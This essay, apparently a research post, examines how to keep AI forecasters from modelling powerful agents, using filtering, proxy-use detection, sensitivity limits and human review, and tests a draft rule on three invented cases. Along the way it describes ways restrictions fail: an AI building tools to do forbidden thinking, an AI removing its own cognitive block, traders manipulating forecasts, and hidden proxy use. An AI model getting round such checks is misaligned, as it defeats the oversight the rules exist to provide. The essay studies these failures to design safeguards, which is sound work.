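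It wrongly allows a forecaster to learn about the agents in other ways. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on biology questions when the prompt contained the relevant research abstract, so a forecaster that searches the news could use information the developer had removed. *Connecting the Dots* showed that a model can also infer a missing fact from the remaining data.

Later training can also undo the filter. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a model trained on data with the programming language Rust filtered out. It scored 17.6% on a test of whether its Rust code compiled, against 44.7% for an unfiltered model. After further training on half a billion tokens of unfiltered data, the scores were 37.4% and 41.1%. A checker would therefore have to inspect every update to the forecaster as well as the original data.

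O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for general tendencies. If so, filtering might keep a model from learning a particular AI system's goals, but the model could still learn to reason about goals from almost any novel.

### Banning all but certain models

A developer could instead limit the methods the forecaster uses to predict anything a powerful agent affects. The checker would read the design and confirm that it contains only, say, counts, fitted lines and small decision trees.

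Arbital's *Nonperson predicate* suggests how to draw up such a list. It describes a test to stop an AI from running computations that are people. The test returns either "Definitely not a person" or "Don't know". It may often return "Don't know" for harmless computations, but it must never clear a person. With a similar test for agent models, enforcers wouldn't have to define modelling exactly. They would only have to identify some methods that certainly don't model agents. But the test also has to clear enough methods to build something useful. Arbital points out that without this requirement, a test that cleared only rocks would be adequate.

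The rule would permit a count of past releases but forbid large neural networks, including many harmless ones, because nobody can rule out that they contain a planner. It would also permit a table that the developer had filled with a forbidden model's answers, like the strategies that Bard and colleagues prepared for their poker program. The rule therefore has to cover how the developer produced the numbers as well as how the forecaster uses them.

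### Banning what inspectors find in the network

Privacy researchers have studied a very similar problem. In 2012, the retailer Target drew criticism for using customers' shopping histories to predict who was pregnant and sell them baby products. A rule against using health records would not have prevented this. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines "proxy use". A program makes proxy use of protected information if one of its intermediate results is strongly associated with that information and also influences the output. The company may be able to work out who is pregnant, but its program must "simulate ignorance" when it makes decisions. Requiring this is more realistic than requiring an AI like Yudkowsky's, which neither knows nor wants to know what is in the basement.

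For a ban on modelling agents, the protected information would be the agent's goal. Datta and colleagues measure the association between an intermediate result X and protected information Z as

d = 1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X,Z)

where H is uncertainty in bits. The result is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for no association. Suppose coding agents have one of two equally common goals, and a signal in the network matches the goal 90% of the time. Each then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other, and the joint uncertainty is 1.47 bits, so d is only 0.36. A signal that matches 99% of the time scores 0.85. Whoever sets the threshold should know that 0.36 already means a fairly good reading of the goal.

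To measure influence, the checker replaces the signal with its value from another record chosen at random and counts how often the forecast changes. If the forecast always follows the signal, it changes half the time, because half of the other records have a different value. If it follows the signal only for the 20% of directories that have no backup, it changes 10% of the time.

The formula measures association in both directions because, if predicting the goal were enough, the rule would forbid almost any network with plenty of data. It may be possible to predict an agent's goal from its full log, but the goal does not determine everything in the log, so the log as a whole gets a low score.

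Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements:

- It counts direct use of the protected information.
- It still counts the use if the program works the information out from other inputs.
- It ignores inputs that have no effect.
- It finds no use when the inputs carry none of the information.

A proxy's effect can cancel out in the overall result. In one of the paper's examples, a retailer hides its targeting by also sending baby advertisements to customers who are not pregnant and never look at advertisements. The mailing list then shows no association with pregnancy, although the program still estimates who is pregnant and uses the estimate. A developer could hide an agent model from outside tests in the same way.

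This rule has weaknesses too. Datta and colleagues assume that nobody tries to evade detection, and their method checks simple models such as decision trees. In a large network, the checker has to rely on probes and causal interventions, and would wrongly allow any goal that nobody thought to look for. The rule would also wrongly forbid some harmless uses, so Datta and colleagues have a person judge whether each detected use is appropriate. A lender, for instance, might be allowed to consider income even if it reveals something about health.

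### Banning sensitivity or harm

A rule based on sensitivity limits how much the forecast may change with the agent's policy. The checker can measure this with a pair of weak agents, as described earlier. A tally fails this rule badly. If one agent has always asked before deleting files and the other never has, the tally gives 100% for the first and 0% for the second, although a tally can hardly contain a mind. But a forecaster that ran a complete simulation of the agent, ignored the result and reported a base rate would pass with a sensitivity of zero, even though the simulated agent would have suffered if it could suffer.

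Under a rule based on harm, the checker identifies what could go wrong and measures whatever would cause it. For blackmail, the checker measures sensitivity and how readily the AI gives in. For mindcrime, it checks whether the forecaster runs a detailed simulation. Such a rule might also accept a remedy other than keeping the AI ignorant. Arbital suggests avoiding goal designs in which a belief about the environment is enough to cause a catastrophe. Avoiding them would protect an AI even if it thought about distant superintelligences.

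This rule forbids nearly everything if the list of harms is vague, since any published price forecast might cause a sell-off. But if the list is too short, the rule misses dangers nobody has discovered yet. A list written in 2015, when Yudkowsky proposed the ban, would not have included subliminal learning, which researchers reported in 2025.

Harm is still the best place to start, because the checker can use it to decide which of the other measurements matter. But a developer cannot measure harm directly in a network, so the checker also needs one of those measurements.

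### Two ways to build the behaviorist genie

Arbital's cleaner design for the behaviorist genie combines a detector with a list of permitted models. The permitted models must clearly not be sapient, the detector must work every time, and the AI must not want to remove these restrictions. If the AI can modify itself, a nonperson predicate must also screen every modification it considers. Arbital suggests a possible exception for the programmers, whose intentions the AI could model in more detail, though not well enough to manipulate them.

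The detector has most trouble with things that agents only partly affect. Suppose weather and fuel costs explain 90% of the variation in electricity prices, and one AI trader's bids explain the other 10%. If the detector reacts to any influence from agents, it will send almost every economic question to the permitted models. If it reacts only when agents explain most of the variation, it will send the electricity price question to the unrestricted model, which can then improve its forecasts by learning whatever explains the last 10%. This is the basement problem again. The detector also can't safely measure the trader's influence by first working out what the trader wants.

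A developer could get around part of this by splitting the forecast. The unrestricted model would forecast only the weather, which the trader does not affect, and would be given no prices. A permitted formula would then turn the weather forecast and fuel costs into a price. If the formula handled the rest well, this would lose at most the 10% that depends on the trader. Splitting the forecast works only if some important causes lie outside the agents' influence. That is true of electricity prices, but much less so of news about an AI company.

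The other design has a known algorithm and does not improve itself. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes builders who understand the algorithms, watch the AI continuously and give up any gains from letting it modify itself. Today's neural networks only partly fit this description, because developers know the training algorithm but need probes and interventions to find out what the network has learned.

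Human monitors also have to approve each subject. At one request per second, Arbital's example of an unmanageable rate, they would face 86,400 requests a day. If each took five minutes, the work would need 900 people on eight-hour shifts. Approving broad subjects would save time, but approving "electricity prices" might also permit a model of the AI trader, so the monitors should approve the data and method along with the subject.

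Even a fixed algorithm doesn't guarantee compliance. Arbital gives the example of people, who cannot rewire their brains to do arithmetic but built calculators. If an AI's permitted way of thinking differs greatly from the way it would prefer to think, it might likewise build a tool to do the forbidden thinking. A forecaster with internet access could ask another company's model what the trader will do. The monitors would therefore have to watch its tools and messages too.

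### Objections to the ban

Christiano objected to the behaviorist genie, saying it would be "shocking" if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. Doing so seemed to him to require both extraordinary coordination and the failure of every reasonable approach to controlling AI. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that people could control until it started thinking about people. He thought such a fault would suggest something deeply wrong that would cause trouble anyway.

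The point about usefulness is much weaker against a ban on thinking about distant superintelligences, since no known task requires it, according to Arbital. For agents on Earth, the strength of the point depends on the task. The experiments on forecasting without agent models suggest that little is lost for short-term prices, but possibly a lot where a few actors determine the outcome. Christiano's second point is harder to answer. A developer can treat the ban as one safeguard among several, but should not rely on it to control an AI that would otherwise be out of control.

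Another objection is that information about an agent can leak. Kumar and Garrabrant note in *Thoughts on Human Models* that even a puzzle reveals something about its author. This objection hardly applies to distant superintelligences, which leave no visible traces, but it does apply to AI systems on Earth. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* offers the reply that information can be present without influencing the output, so a rule about use, unlike a rule about knowledge, can tolerate some leakage.

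Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that an AI without human models could not work out what its users want. That worry does not apply here, because a forecaster can learn its users' wishes without modelling a rival AI. But allowing it to model people creates another problem, because the machinery that language models use for people's outdated beliefs also handles photographs and computer code. A forecaster could therefore easily apply it to an AI system.

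The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, in a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, objected that avoiding human models rules out human oversight of the AI's thinking. If people give feedback on how the AI reasons, as well as on its results, the AI will learn about those people to satisfy them. Shah guessed that for physics, such feedback might increase the human information in the system tenfold, a figure he admitted to making up. For marketing, the feedback would hardly matter, because the task is already about people.

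Garrabrant replied that a system with no human models is easier to oversee. Garrabrant thought researchers might learn, with perhaps 20 years of work, to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that models its overseers legitimately from one that is trying to manipulate them.

Shah's objection mostly does not apply to powerful agents, since human overseers teach a forecaster about humans. It would apply if the developer used a powerful AI to judge the forecaster's reasoning, because the forecaster would then learn what that AI rewards. Garrabrant's reply applies well to powerful agents. Checking that a forecaster never considers a rival AI is easier than checking that it considers the rival without coming under its influence.

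A LessWrong post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, argues that a capable AI would have a reason to remove the block. In its example, an AI that values its human creators reads a story about a mysterious figure who may be an alien, and notices that it cannot think about distant superintelligences. The block looks like a sensible precaution by its creators, but it could also be the work of a superintelligence impersonating them, so the AI removes it to find out. The post describes an AI that can think about such agents without being exploited as preferable, but acknowledges that it offers no way to build one.

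By the post's own account, this is a single scenario. It requires an AI that can edit itself and whose goals depend on who its creators really are. A forecaster with neither feature has no such motive. For an AI with both, the objection is serious, and it is why Yudkowsky wanted the limit to be reflectively stable. For ordinary forecasters, the builders' own updates are a greater concern, since the Rust model recovered most of its missing ability through routine training, without any motive to do so.

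### A draft of the rule

A rule that takes account of these objections could read as follows:

> The forecaster may not simulate a listed agent, or base a forecast on a representation of the agent's goals or beliefs, unless a reviewer has named the possible harm and approved the use. If the harm is that the agent could influence the forecast, the forecast's sensitivity to the agent must stay below the level at which the agent would gain from influencing it.

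The reviewer should approve nothing for distant superintelligences. The checker should fix the thresholds for AI systems on Earth before testing anything. The judgements below use thresholds of 0.3 for association, 5% for influence and 0.2 for sensitivity. These and all the test results are invented for illustration.

### Forecast A: tomorrow's price

A trading firm forecasts tomorrow's price with a formula based on the last thirty days of prices. A formula this simple cannot contain a hostile or suffering mind. The more realistic harm is that an AI trader moves the price to change the forecast and therefore the firm's orders. The checker first applies the definition based on goals, beliefs or simulation, then measures sensitivity.

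For the outside test, the exchange announces that its fee will fall tomorrow. Traders postpone their purchases, but the formula's forecast does not account for this because its only inputs are past prices. For the inside test, the checker compares the formula's terms with the traders' goals and finds an association of 0.02. Comparing the terms with the traders' next orders instead would be a mistake. If a trader buys after every fall in price, yesterday's fall predicts that trader's next order perfectly, even though it is only a fact about the price.

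The largest trader places 0.1% of the orders and can shift the forecast chance of a rise by 0.01 by changing its policy. Suppose moving the price costs this trader $1 million and fully controlling the firm's response would be worth $5 million. Manipulation would bring in 0.01 × $5 million, or $50,000, which is less than it costs, so the checker permits the formula.

Now suppose that one AI trader places half of the orders and can shift the forecast by 0.3. The formula is the same and still represents no goal, so a rule about the network's contents permits it. A rule about sensitivity forbids it, because 0.3 is above the limit of 0.2. The rules give different results because they are meant to prevent different harms. No mind is at risk here, but manipulation now brings in $1.5 million and costs $1 million. The best decision is to keep the formula and have the firm trade half as much on it.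 Controlling the firm's response is then worth only $2.5 million, so manipulation brings in $750,000, less than it costs.

### Forecast B: a release by an AI company

A language model reads the news and gives a 45% chance that an AI company will release a new model this month. The base rate for similar companies is 30%. The forecast could do harm if the company's own AI system influences it, or if the forecaster simulates that system and passes on its persuasive text.

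Whether the forecaster breaks the ban depends on which agents the ban covers. If the ban treats the company and its AI advisers as a single agent, as the earlier comparison of definitions did, the forecaster clearly breaks it, because it reasons about the company's plans. But the harms named here come from the AI system, and the ban is not meant for companies run by people, so the checker lists only the AI system.

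In the outside test, the checker edits the news. A report that a rival has just released a model raises the forecast from 45% to 60%, so the forecaster accounts for the company's incentives. A report that the company's AI has advised a delay lowers the forecast only to 44%. Inside the network, replacing the representation of the AI's advice changes the yes-or-no prediction in 1% of cases, below the 5% threshold. Sensitivity to the AI's policy is about 0.01, and the checker finds no sign of a simulation.

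The checker permits the forecast, but only as a number, so that no text from an imagined AI reaches the user. The approval covers only the ways of representing the AI that the checker tested. If the report about the AI's advice had moved the forecast by 25 points, the developer would have had to use the base rate of 30% or ask the reviewer for an exception.

### Forecast C: a coding agent's next action

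A developer uses its coding agent's logs to train a forecaster that predicts whether the agent will ask before deleting a directory. The forecaster comes from a different model family, to reduce the chance that it picks up the agent's traits. Besides acquiring those traits, the forecaster could cause harm if somebody runs the commands it predicts and loses files.

In the outside test, the checker corrupts a backup and logs the corruption. The forecast probability that the agent will ask rises from 5% to 80%, and the agent asks 90% of the time. Comparing an agent that asks with one that doesn't gives a sensitivity of 0.85. Inside the forecaster's network, a signal matches the agent's goal in 90% of records, with an association of 0.36. In an untrained copy, it matches in 60%, with an association of 0.01. Replacing the signal changes the forecast in 25% of cases. The signal is decodable and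 causally used, which are graded signs of modelling, so the forecaster models the agent.

Without an exception, the draft rule forbids this forecast, but the reviewer should approve it. The developer already runs the agent itself, so a partial model of it adds little danger of a hostile or suffering mind. High sensitivity is also useful here because it can give the agent a reason to ask, as in the earlier example of wider permissions. The approval should require that nobody run the predicted commands, that the agent not query the forecaster, and that the developer check the forecaster's own conduct on coding tasks.

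This reasoning does not extend to a rival's more capable system. The developer does not already run that system, cannot check its goals and cannot stop it from testing a public forecaster. The reviewer should therefore allow only a tally of the system's past actions and keep the forecasts private.

The table shows what each rule would decide if enforcers applied it alone.

| Rule | A: many small traders | A: one dominant trader | B: reasoning from the news | C: forecaster trained on logs |
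|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data about powerful agents | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Only counts and simple formulas | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No goals, beliefs or simulation in the network | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Sensitivity below 0.2 | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Prevention of the named harm | Permitted | Permitted with smaller trades | Permitted as a number only | Permitted with conditions |
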